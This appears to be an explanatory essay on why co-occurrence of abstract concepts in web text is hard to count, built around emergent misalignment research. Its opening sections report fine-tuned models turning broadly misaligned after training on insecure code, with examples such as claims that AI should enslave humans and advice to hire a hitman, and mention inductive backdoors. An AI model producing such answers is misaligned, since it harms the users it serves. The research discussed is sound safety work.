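# Why associations between abstract concepts in web text are hard to count

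## Why would anyone count associations between ideas, and which number would they need?

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a corpus, which is a large collection of documents, here mostly web pages. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller dataset. When a fine-tuned model behaves in a way nobody planned, researchers often look for the reason in the corpus. They suggest that two ideas tend to appear together in web text, so training a model on one also brings out the other. This is a claim about frequencies, and it should be possible to check it by counting.

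A much-discussed case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples begins to behave harmfully in a broad range of situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in a machine-learning conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Warncke and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Nature*, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

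### The insecure-code experiment

The researchers assembled 6,000 synthetic examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies with code that has a security hole, without any comment or warning. In one example, the user wants a function that copies a file. The assistant's code copies the file and then opens its permissions to everyone on the machine, which the user never asked for. After the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples, it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on a separate set of coding tasks.

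It also changed in ways unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to grade the answers for harm. They report that 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. The answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. The rates depend a good deal on the questions, though. GPT-4o's rate was 5.9% on a larger set, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*.

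The team trained three kinds of control model, and none showed similar misalignment. One learned from secure code, and one learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code as in the main experiment, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example for a class on computer security. This third control matters most here because only the user's side of the conversation differs from the main experiment.

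The vocabulary of the code also reveals little. A referee for *Nature* suspected that words such as "exploit", "kill" and "payload" might explain the result. In the article's *Peer Review File*, the authors replied that they had removed comments and searched for security terms. "Kill" and "exploit" never occur in the dataset, and "payload" occurs five times in 6,000 rows, inside ordinary function calls.

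Betley and colleagues hypothesized that the misalignment comes from the perceived intent of the assistant, and not just the content of its messages. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) built a general account around a similar idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. In their view, pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, meaning the sorts of character who might produce a given text, and each fine-tuning example is evidence about which persona the assistant has. Personas that would have given that reply to that request gain weight, and the others lose it. Someone who slips a vulnerability into code for a person who wanted help is probably not a competent and ethical assistant, but may be malicious, out to sabotage users, or merely sarcastic, so those personas gain weight. If the user asked for insecure code, supplying it is evidence only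 that the assistant follows instructions.

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a closely related account, in which the training amplifies a latent persona that already prefers insecure code.

One of the *Nature* referees objected to the talk of perceived intent. The referee wrote that the educational prompts might simply supply a strong benign context that overrides the effect, without the model inferring anything about motives. The authors replied with later findings, including that subtly bad advice produces slightly more misalignment than obviously bad advice. That is evidence against a crude reaction to nasty-looking text, but it doesn't seem to rule out the referee's explanation of the educational control. The choice between the two explanations may not matter much for counting, because both require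 some link in the training text between this sort of code and something hostile.

There is some reason to look for that link in pretraining. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model that had not yet been trained to act as a chat assistant, and it too gave misaligned answers at a high rate. This model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a template for a web application, which made it harder to distinguish misaligned answers from insecure code. Still, the result suggests that the effect does not depend on how a developer trains the assistant after pretraining.

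### What a count would be for

A null model is a simple prediction that a result must beat before it counts as surprising. Emergent misalignment lacks an agreed one, and the reports in the *Peer Review File* show referees judging the result by their own expectations instead. Referee 1 found the step from insecure code to misanthropy very surprising because the two look so different. Referee 2 thought the result unsurprising, since earlier work had found a single direction inside language models that controls whether they refuse requests. The authors objected that refusing harmful requests is a separate matter from volunteering harmful answers.

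A count from the corpus could replace those expectations. If documents with insecure code come from malicious authors far more often than documents in general do, one would predict from the corpus that training on insecure code causes some drift toward malice, and only the size of the drift would need explaining. If there is no such association, the explanation from the corpus becomes doubtful, at least in its simple form.

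Referee 2 asked for roughly this. The analyses that the referee would have found "crucially important" included examining the pretraining datasets to see whether they helped explain the generalisation, or using influence functions, which estimate how much individual training documents contribute to a model's output. The authors called these "great questions" and left them for future work, as "substantial projects in their own right". The referee's second report pressed for mechanistic or conceptual analysis in general and did not raise the pretraining data again. The published article lists the cause of emergent misalignment as an open question.

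### The dispute over base rates

Marks and colleagues' post *The persona selection model* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a critic commented that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. If the fine-tuned model had stayed harmless, the critic argued, the explanation would have been that secure code is hard to write and most people who write insecure code are untrained and well-meaning. The critic wanted predictions registered in advance. A count of associations would be useful here, since someone could make it before running the fine-tuning.

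Someone writing as an author of the post replied that the training examples do not look like accidents, because there is no apparent reason for the vulnerability. They found it implausible that this sort of behaviour is associated more with good intentions than with malice, edginess or sarcasm.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about the 6,000 examples themselves. According to the critic, developers write code open to SQL injection (an attack that inserts database commands through an input field) every day, and plenty of people open all permissions on a file just to get rid of an error message. The post's author estimated that unprompted permission changes make up about a sixth of the data, then picked another example at random, this one from an app for remote medical care. In it, the assistant's code passes data from users straight to a Python function whose documentation warns in red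 against using it with untrusted data. The author added that the assistant fills in only a few lines of a template in these examples, and that those lines always contain a vulnerability.

This does not undermine the critic's main argument, because that argument depends on base rates, or how common each concept is in the corpus as a whole. The critic granted that insecure code is more likely than other code to be malicious. But if poor engineers far outnumber competent attackers, then P(malicious|insecure), the probability that the author is malicious given that the code is insecure, is still very small. A model that stayed harmless 99% of the time would then fit the theory, and emergent misalignment would count against the theory because it would imply that this probability is close to 1.

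The post's author replied that only an increase in malicious behaviour over the original model matters. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning removes the effect of how common malice already was.

The critic's "close to 1" does not match the experiment, in which GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% on a wider set. Those percentages are not estimates of P(malicious|insecure) either, because a malicious character may well give a bored user ordinary advice. The author wrongly states as common ground that P(malicious|insecure) is greater than P(not malicious|insecure). The critic had just argued the reverse, and is right about that if careless programmers far outnumber attackers.

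The author's argument requires a different inequality, P(malicious|insecure) > P(malicious|secure). If it holds, training on insecure code should push a model further toward malice than training on secure code does, even if malice is rare in both groups.

The critic found a related case harder to dismiss. *The persona selection model* cites an experiment in which a model learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states. The critic argued that the modern internet is so much larger than the surviving text from the 1800s that some obscure online subculture might account for most uses of the old names, but admitted that this was a stretch. This guess about frequencies would be fairly easy to check, since bird names are words and many texts are dated.

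### Two true numbers from one corpus

An example with made-up figures shows how both parties to the dispute can be right about the facts. In a corpus of 1 billion documents, 1,000,000 contain insecure code (concept A), 2,000,000 show a malicious author (concept B), and 20,000 do both.

| Invented corpus | Malicious author | No malicious author | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
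| No insecure code | 1,980,000 | 997,020,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 998,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Co-occurrence is the presence of two words or concepts in the same unit of text. With the document as the unit, A and B co-occur 20,000 times. The conditional probability P(B|A) is the share of documents with A that also have B:

P(B|A) = 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2%

So 49 out of 50 documents with insecure code show no malicious author, and the critic's armies of poor engineers are real. The base rate P(B), however, is only 0.2%. Lift puts the two together by dividing how often A and B occur together by how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

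lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = 0.00002 / (0.001 × 0.002) = 10

A lift of 1 means no association. In this corpus, chance alone would put 2,000 documents in the cell for both concepts, and there are 20,000. The same 10 comes out of dividing P(B|A) by P(B). Researchers who work with text often take the logarithm and call the result pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log2(lift) = log2(10) ≈ 3.3 bits

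The base-2 logarithm of the lift is zero when two concepts have no association and negative when they occur together less often than chance predicts. It rises by one bit each time the lift doubles.

The critic can therefore cite 2% and the post's author a tenfold increase, and both are correct. Which figure belongs in the null model depends on what fine-tuning is assumed to do. If fine-tuning made a model imitate the average author of insecure code, the relevant figure would be 2%, and even a fairly small amount of broad misalignment would look excessive. Marks and colleagues instead treat every training example as evidence, which accumulates across examples.

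Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how quickly this can happen. Each independent example of insecure code multiplies the odds of a malicious author by P(A|B) / P(A|not B), which is 1% divided by 0.098%, or about 10.2. The base rate enters only once, as starting odds of 1 to 499, so three examples would bring the odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of malice. One commenter under the post suggested asking how many bits of evidence it would take to raise a theory to a given probability. Reaching even odds here takes about nine bits, at a little over three bits per example, and the experiment had 6,000 examples.

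This arithmetic surely overstates the support for the theory. It treats the examples as independent, which they are not, and it compares the malicious author with everyone else in the corpus, most of whom write no code. A careless programmer would also produce a long run of insecure replies. If we compared the malicious author with a careless programmer instead, the ratio could be close to 1 or below it, and then no number of examples would favour malice.

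The lift of 10 has the same problem, because it compares documents containing insecure code with the whole corpus, including recipes and football reports. Suppose malicious authors were equally common, at 2%, among documents with secure code. The lift would still be 10, but the insecurity of the code would be no sign of malice, because the association would be between malice and code in general. The post's author needs the ratio of P(malicious|insecure) to P(malicious|secure), so somebody also has to find and count the documents with secure code. Betley and colleagues trained a model on secure code for much the same reason.

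In a real corpus, the table's counts aren't known in advance. Some method has to find the documents that have each concept, and it will miss some and wrongly flag others. Its recall is the share it finds of all the documents that truly have the concept. Its precision is the share of the documents it flags that truly have the concept. If a method flagged 800,000 documents in the invented corpus as insecure code, and 600,000 of them really contained it, its recall would be 60% and its precision 75%.

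The number of documents that contain both concepts is the most important count and the hardest to obtain. Only one document in 50,000 contains both, so someone who read a random sample of 100,000 documents and judged every one correctly would expect to find two.

### The unit: passage, document, author or site

The number of associations depends on whether they are counted by passage, document or author. If a programmer publishes an insecure library on one website and boasts about break-ins on another, a count by passage or document misses the connection. A count by author records it, but only if someone can tell that both accounts belong to the same person. A long forum thread can cause the opposite problem. If a novice's unsafe script and a stranger's threats appear on the same page, a count by document records a co-occurrence that a count by author would not.

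Larger units also lower the maximum possible lift. Lift can't exceed 1/P(B), because at most every unit with insecure code also has a malicious author. In the invented corpus, that maximum is 500 when counting by document. If a fifth of all sites had at least one malicious author, counting the same corpus by site would lower the maximum to 5, and a lift of 10 would be impossible.

The way models learn gives only partial guidance on whether to count associations by passage, document or author. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the text before it, so it has direct access to an association within one document but mostly lacks information about whether two websites share an author. This favours counting by passage or document. But the explanation being tested is about kinds of people and what else they tend to write, which is a reason to count by author.

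Models can evidently also learn an association from a statement about it, which complicates counting whatever unit is chosen. *The persona selection model* describes an experiment in which a model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model did so in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. Similarly, a news story about a saboteur who hid a flaw in a company's software would add nothing to the count of 20,000, because it contains no insecure code and its author is a journalist, but it might still teach the association.

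### The concept: insecure code, or insecure code without a warning

The concept to count is probably not "insecure code" but something like insecure code given without warning to a person who asked for help. The code by itself cannot be what matters, because the effect disappeared in the control where the user requested insecure code. Betley and colleagues describe their training data as insecure code whose insecurity the assistant does not disclose to the user, and report that a benign motivation such as security education prevents the misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the work hosted by FAR.AI, the speaker describes the user as "kind of a novice" with a very simple request and calls the assistant's behaviour malicious.

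A count of insecure code in general would include many documents that don't fit the narrower concept. A security tutorial displays a flaw and explains it, so it is the web's equivalent of the control that showed no effect. The critic's examples of old code and of personal scripts never meant to be secure don't involve anyone asking for help. All of these are among the million documents of concept A, so the lift for the narrower concept could be well above or well below 10.

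Narrowing the concept creates another problem. Someone answering a question on a programming forum may not mention a vulnerability because they are hiding it or because they do not know about it, and the text can be identical in both cases. Counting both kinds of answer would include careless programmers again, but counting only deliberate concealment would make malice part of the definition of A. P(B|A) would then be close to 100% whatever the corpus contained, so the count could not test anything.

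The other concept, a malicious author, needs the same care. Attackers seldom reveal their intent in what they write, so counting documents that visibly "show a malicious author" may capture fictional villains better than real criminals. Malice may also be the wrong trait to count. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared models' internal representations before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features. According to Betley and colleagues' summary in the *Peer Review File*, the five features with the strongest influence on misalignment were a toxic persona and four that involve sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic descriptions of what not to do. If joke advice connects bad code to bad answers, even a perfect count of malicious authors would measure the wrong association.

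## Why does searching for words miss the association?

The simplest way to fill in the table of counts is to search the corpus for words. A researcher could draw up one list of terms for insecure code, such as "vulnerability" and "SQL injection", and another for malicious authors, such as "attacker" and "sabotage". They could then calculate a lift from the number of documents that match each list and the number that match both. Existing tools can do this on trillions of words, and their word counts are exact. But many documents involve a concept without containing any of the words for it. Missing these documents can be harmless or can make the lift badly wrong, depending on which ones the search misses.

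### How exact search counts a string

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built Infini-gram, a search engine that counts any string of tokens in a corpus of trillions. Older systems stored a table of phrases and their counts, which grows rapidly as the phrases get longer. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token phrases alone would take 28 terabytes. Infini-gram instead uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text.

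The paper's toy example is the string "aabaca". A suffix is whatever runs from a given letter to the end, so this string has six of them. In alphabetical order they are:

| Row | Starts at letter | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Suffixes that begin with the same letters are next to each other, so to count a string the program only has to find the first and last rows that begin with it. Rows 1 to 4 begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times. Only row 3 begins with "ab", so that pair occurs once. To find a row, the program checks the middle of the list, narrows the search to the half that contains the row, and repeats. For a list of 1.4 trillion entries, this takes about 40 steps.

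Infini-gram does the same with tokens instead of letters. It stores each token in two bytes and each position in five, so the index needs seven bytes per token. Liu and colleagues took about two days on one machine with 128 processors to index RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. After that, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

The engine can also retrieve documents that match a combination of terms, such as any word from one list together with any word from another. Measuring co-occurrence requires this kind of query because a plain count tallies occurrences rather than documents. A page that uses "exploit" forty times adds forty to the plain count.

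Because the match has to be exact, the count is usually too low. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used infini-gram to count how often sentences from famous novels appear in the training data of two families of language models, and calls the count a lower bound. A copy with a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place is a different sequence of tokens, so the index doesn't count it. In one batch of sentences from six novels, the index found 585 sentences but returned zero for another 49, although all six books are in the corpus. A broken index also returns zero, so Nik Khah began every batch with a sentence known to be present ("It is a truth universally acknowledged") and saved no results if its count was zero.

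Small changes in wording can make a search miss many more matches than changes in punctuation do. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and found "olympics gold medalist" 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times.

Counts also fall sharply as a phrase gets longer. *Koala* (Vu, He and colleagues, 2023) indexed the public part of the training data for OPT, a language model from Meta. In one large web portion of that data, "plastic bags" occurs 39,722 times, "plastic bags floating" 34 times, and "plastic bags floating in the ocean" 4 times. The last count misses most of the text that connects plastic bags with the sea, because most writers who make the connection use other words or put the bags and the ocean in different sentences.

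A lower bound on the count of a string is also a lower bound on the count of a concept only if every match refers to that concept. This is roughly true for a long sentence from *Moby Dick* but often false for a single word. "Backdoor", for instance, is also a term for a way of paying into an American retirement account. Even if there were no false matches, and the counts for A, for B and for both were all too low, the lift could still be too high, because it divides the count for both by the product of the counts for A and B.

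### How a document can carry an association

Search works best when the author states the connection, as in this invented news report: "The contractor left the login page open to SQL injection on purpose, so that he could get back in after they fired him." A word list that includes "SQL injection" finds the flaw. But even this sentence doesn't contain "malicious", "attacker" or "sabotage", so the search finds the motive only if someone thought to add "on purpose" to the list, and that phrase also appears in a vast number of harmless sentences.

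Code usually shows its flaw without naming it. This line looks up a user in a database:

`query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

The program joins whatever the visitor typed to a database command, which leaves it open to SQL injection. A programmer recognises the problem at once, but a search for words like "insecure" misses it because the code doesn't contain them. Searching for an exact string of code would find only one version of the problem, because the names of tables and variables differ between programs.

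The data from the insecure-code experiment are of this kind too, which is why a search for security terms found almost nothing in them.

Readers often infer malice from the setting or the tone. Suppose somebody posts a spreadsheet macro that deletes files, under the title "Free invoice template for my old boss, who never reads what he runs :)". Most readers would see the intent, but a word list can't detect it because every word in the title is harmless. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025), a study of common-sense reasoning in language models, discusses a similar step called bridging, which means inferring a relationship that the text doesn't mention.

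Denials and quotations cause the opposite error. "We found no evidence that the developer who introduced this vulnerability was malicious" contains a word from each list, so the search records a co-occurrence even though the sentence is a denial. A document in which a security company quotes a blackmailer's threats in full will also match the list for malicious authors. Neither document belongs in the cell for insecure code by malicious authors.

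Finally, the two halves of an association can be in different documents. A manual might warn that a function runs any code hidden in the file it opens, while a forum for thieves recommends the same function without explaining why. Each document matches at most one list, so the count of documents matching both stays at zero. Someone could connect the two pages by searching for the function's name, but they would have to know about the link already.

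### How much do searchers miss?

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues first measured how much people's vocabularies differ while working on computer commands and catalogues. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987) reports their study of the words people spontaneously choose for things in five domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. They estimated that if a system accepted only its designer's favourite word, users would fail on 80 to 90% of their attempts in many common situations.

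The same four researchers had reported similar figures in 1983. Durusau writes on his blog that random pairs of people in that earlier study used the same word for an object only 10 to 20% of the time, and that the material included main-course recipes.

These percentages suggest that a researcher's first list of search terms will probably be much too short. Furnas and colleagues recommended letting a system accept as many alternative names as possible. The percentages don't estimate recall for a corpus search, however, because a person naming an object gives one word, while a web page has hundreds of words that might include a familiar term, and a researcher can search for many terms at once.

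*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested full-text searches by people who had good reason to be thorough. Lawyers were using a collection of just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, to defend a company in a large lawsuit. Two of the lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches on STAIRS, IBM's full-text system, and sent back what they found. The lawyers judged each document and could ask for as many new searches as they liked. A request was complete only when the lawyer stated in writing that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

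To estimate the true figure, Blair and Maron looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They set aside what the searches had already found and drew random samples from the parts of the remainder where they expected to find many relevant documents. A random sample of the whole collection, if kept to a manageable size, would have contained too few, because relevant documents usually made up less than 2% of the collection. The lawyers judged the samples believing these were results of their own searches. Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods.

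Precision averaged 79%, and recall averaged 20%. Recall for individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The 20% average is a maximum, because the unsampled parts could have contained more relevant documents.

The lawyers were astonished, but their mistake is understandable because they saw only the documents that the search returned. Most of those were relevant, and the lawyers had no information about the ones it didn't return. Anyone counting concepts by word search also lacks information about the texts that the search misses.

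Longer lists of search terms helped but did not solve the problem. For one request, the searchers had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more words and phrases that brought up further relevant documents. For another, the list grew from four terms to 48. When they followed the phrase "trap correction" through the files, they found the same thing under the names "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They stopped after more than 40 hours because they had run out of time. Some documents never used the general term. Where the lawyers had searched for "steel quantity", for example, relevant papers gave numbers of girders and beams, much as the line of code above shows a flaw without mentioning one.

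In discussing the experiment, Salton (1986) noted that most text-retrieval systems let users shorten search terms to their stems and add broader, narrower or related terms. STAIRS also had a thesaurus function, but someone had to fill in the thesaurus by hand.

The exact recall of 20% probably doesn't carry over to a web corpus. Those lawyers wanted documents useful for a particular question in a lawsuit, and some of the relevant papers dated from before the accident at issue, so they could not have mentioned it. The searchers also had to read what they found, so they kept adding terms to get a manageable number of results, and each added term excluded relevant documents. Someone who only wants a count can keep the search broad, but then the false matches stay in. For a concept that occurs in one document out of a thousand, they could easily outnumber the real ones.

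### When do the misses matter?

Low recall would be a nuisance but no obstacle if the documents went missing at random. Let r_A be the recall of the search for insecure code and r_B its recall for malicious authors. Let r_AB be the share of the documents with both concepts in which the search finds both. If there are no false matches, the search records r_A × P(A) in place of P(A), r_B × P(B) in place of P(B), and r_AB × P(A and B) in place of P(A and B). Putting these into the definition of lift gives:

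measured lift = true lift × r_AB / (r_A × r_B)

Suppose a search of the invented corpus has 20% recall for each concept. It finds 200,000 of the 1,000,000 documents with insecure code and 400,000 of the 2,000,000 with a malicious author. Among a billion documents, these two groups would overlap by 80 documents by chance. The measured lift is the actual overlap divided by 80, so it depends only on how many of the 20,000 documents with both concepts the search finds.

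| Invented corpus: r_AB | Documents found with both | Measured lift |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 800 | 10 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 50 |
| 0.4% | 80 | 1 |

In the first row, the misses are independent. In documents that contain both concepts, the search finds each concept at its usual rate of 20%, whether or not it finds the other, so it finds both in 4% of them. These are the documents that matter most, and the search misses 96% of them, but the lift is still exactly right.

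In the second row, an author who names the flaw with the word "vulnerability" always names the motive with the word "sabotage" too, so whenever the search finds one concept it also finds the other. The measured lift is 50, five times the true value.

In the third row, malicious authors name the flaws in their code at a tenth of the usual rate, which lowers r_AB from 4% to 0.4%. A researcher would report that insecure code and malice are unrelated, even though malice is ten times as likely when code is insecure.

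With both recalls at 20%, the measured lift could be anything from 0 to 250, because the search might find all 20,000 of the documents with both concepts or none of them. Better recall only partly solves this. If the search found 90% of the documents for each concept, the measured lift couldn't exceed about 12.3, but it could still be 0, because the 100,000 documents with insecure code that the search missed could include all 20,000 with both concepts. An ordinary test of recall would be unlikely to reveal this, since its result would depend almost entirely on the 98% of documents with insecure code that show no malicious author.

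Blair and Maron found an example of this in a lawsuit, where the lawyers wanted every document about an accident and searched for "accident" together with relevant names. Critical or accusing writers tended to call it an accident, but those who were personally involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. A count of "accident" would therefore have missed documents by the people involved more often than documents by others. This is only one lawsuit, and Blair and Maron don't say how many documents followed the pattern, but a search for malicious programmers might fail in a similar way.

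We can also expect a word search to miss documents unevenly, because people leave the obvious unsaid. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme called this reporting bias and pointed out that it makes how often something appears in text a poor guide to how often it happens. In the text they counted, "murdered" was far more common than "exhaled", although everyone exhales all day and few people are murdered.

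A word search depends on what authors name, which can differ from what their documents show. Whether the documents match the world doesn't matter here, because a language model learns from the text. Someone who shares a script for renaming holiday photos has no reason to mention that it is insecure, and may not know. Someone who brags about breaking into a company will probably describe both the security hole and the grudge. A word search would then miss most careless programmers and find most braggarts, so the measured lift would be too high. Reports of break-ins by journalists and investigators would add false matches and raise it further, while attackers who prefer to stay hidden would lower it.

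The search results can't show which of these effects is larger. Estimating r_AB requires a sample of documents that contain both concepts and were found without searching for the words. Documents with both concepts are so rare that a team would have to read a million random documents to find about 20. At a recall of 4%, the word search would most likely have found one or none of those 20.

Reporting bias also makes it hard to count secure code, which we need for a comparison with insecure code. Few people say that ordinary code is secure. Pages that contain the phrase "secure code" are mostly about security, so they probably mention attackers more often than the average page with secure code does. Using them for the comparison would make malice look too common among people who write secure code, and could hide a real difference between them and people who write insecure code.

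### Matching similar words

Some misses come from spelling and synonyms, and newer tools can recover many of these. *SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) compares word vectors instead of requiring exact matches. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways have similar vectors. For each word in the query, the program lists all vocabulary words whose vectors are similar enough, then finds where words from these lists occur in the same order as in the query. For example, a search for "Theorem 1" also finds "Lemma 5".

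The original program became slow or ran out of memory on very large corpora. *SoftMatcha 2* combines word vectors with a suffix array, which can look up only one string at a time. Because the number of similar strings multiplies with every word in the query, the program builds them word by word and drops any that don't occur in the corpus. For "olympics gold medal", it finds terms in the corpus similar to "olympics", extends each with terms similar to "gold", keeps the phrases that occur, and does the same for "medal". On the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, 95% of test queries took less than 0.28 seconds.

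The program scores each candidate by comparing it with the query word by word. If c is the cosine similarity of a pair of words, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction and is at most 1, the score for the whole phrase is:

similarity = 1 − log_β( Σ(β^(1−c) − 1) + 1 )

The sum runs over the pairs of words, and Yoneda and colleagues set β to 10,000. The formula gives a result slightly below the lowest similarity, so one bad match gives the whole phrase a low score. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "bronze medals" scores about 0.62 as a match for "gold medal". The program also allows extra or missing words, with a small penalty for words like "the" and a larger one for words that carry more information. Allowing missing words greatly changes some counts. "Importance of the machine learning" occurs 103 times, while the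 version without "the" occurs 12,662 times.

Yoneda and colleagues used the tool to check whether questions from seven standard tests of language models had leaked into FineWeb-Edu. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. Soft matching flagged 36 more, and the researchers read these and found that 29 were real leaks. Of the 29, 18 were near copies with changes such as an added comma, and 11 had the same wording with different numbers. The gain was useful but modest, and it came from a search for near copies. Documents about the same idea usually share much less wording.

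The tool compares single words, so it can't match a word to a phrase. Yoneda and colleagues give the example of "U.S." and "United States", and the tool would have the same trouble matching "backdoor" to "a way in that only he knew about". It might well have found "incident" for the lawyers who searched for "accident", but not the minutes that began without naming anything. It also misses the line of code that joins strings, because that line contains no word close to "insecure".

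Words with similar vectors can also differ in meaning. In the examples from Deguchi and colleagues, a search for "John was born in" also finds "Edward had died in". In *SoftMatcha 2*, "olympics silver medalist" scores 84.8% as a match for "olympics gold medalist", while the British spelling "medallist" scores 89.1%. A search that matches birth with death may also match "secure" with "insecure". If so, loosening the match would add many false matches for concept A and still miss the code that nobody describes. A stricter threshold would remove some false matches but also some real synonyms, so the count would depend on where the researcher set the threshold.

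### Where words are enough

Word search works much better when the concept is a short list of strings. In the paper that reported the insecure-code experiment, Betley, Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to continue number sequences. The answers in the training data included many numbers with hateful or sinister meanings, such as 666 and the neo-Nazi code 1488. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers, mainly when the researchers formatted their questions like the training data.

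To look for the source of this in a corpus, one can search for "1488" directly. People write the number far more often than they allude to it, so recall should be close to 100%. Precision would probably be lower, because 1488 is also a year, a price and a page number. Some tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so a search of an index of their tokens would also match the 1488 inside 714882. Someone would have to read a sample of the matches to estimate how many carry the hateful meaning.

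The bird names are easier to search for. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on 208 bird names that appear in Audubon's 19th-century work *The Birds of America* but are no longer used. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. An old name such as "Ferruginous Thrush", for the bird now known as the brown thrasher, is distinctive enough that a search for it should return few false matches. An exact search would miss some names because of scanning errors and variant spellings, but soft matching could probably recover some of them.

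When r_A is close to 100%, the formula for the measured lift simplifies, and the lift is accurate as long as the method for finding concept B works as well on documents with A as on the rest of the corpus. For the birds, B is text from the 19th century, and dates are easier to establish than motives. But a website that reproduces Audubon's book has a modern date, even though its text is nearly two centuries old. A search that relied on page dates would miss B most often in the documents that contain the old names, so the measured lift would be too low. The names are probably rare enough that a researcher could read a good sample of the pages and date the text itself. The same sample would test the critic's guess that some obscure modern subculture accounts for most uses of the names.

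## Can embeddings find what words miss?

The soft search in the last section compared vectors for single words. Newer models produce one vector, called an embedding, for a whole sentence or page, and place similar texts close together. A search can match the macro titled "Free invoice template for my old boss" to a description of what it does, even if the two share no words. Embeddings find many documents that word search misses, but they don't produce a count, and they often fail to separate documents about a topic from documents that are examples of it.

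### How a text becomes a vector

Most embedding models are adapted language models. They split a text into tokens, compute a vector for each token that also reflects its neighbours, and combine these vectors into one for the whole text. *Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2023) averages the token vectors. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,000 numbers.

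Developers train such a model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the vectors in each pair closer together and moves the vectors of mismatched texts apart. The model's measure of similarity therefore depends on the pairs, and Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the usual training sets mix several kinds of similarity.

To compare a query q with a document d, a program normally computes their cosine similarity:

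cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the products, and |q| is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose the query is "code written by someone who means harm", and that the vectors have only three numbers each:

| Invented example | Vector | Length | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 1 |
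| Guide to recognising malicious code | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 0.89 |
| The invoice macro | (2, 2, −1) | 3 | 0.44 |

For the guide, the products are 2, 2 and 4. They add up to 8, and 8 / (3 × 3) is 0.89. For the macro, they are 2, 4 and −2, which add up to 4, and 4 / (3 × 3) is 0.44. A search engine computes the document vectors once and stores them. For each new query, it computes the query's vector, sorts the documents by cosine, and returns the top ten or thousand.

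### A ranking has no natural end

Embedding search computes a cosine similarity between the query and every document, so a search for something that never occurs in the corpus still returns a full list. To get a total, researchers have to choose a similarity cut-off and count the documents above it.

This would work perfectly if all relevant documents scored above some cut-off and all others below it. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, start from this condition but call it too brittle to be useful in practice, because a tiny change to a document can move its score across the cut-off. Even where a clean cut-off exists, it may differ from query to query, and the scores don't show where it is.

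The right similarity cut-off differs from model to model. *ELITE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar questions about novels were to several kinds of text. For one type of question, randomly chosen sentences averaged 0.37 under the model Mxbai-embed-large, while clues that a language model had written to help answer the question averaged only 0.32 under Jina-v3-retrieval. A cut-off of 0.35 would therefore accept the typical random sentence with the first model and reject the typical useful clue with the second.

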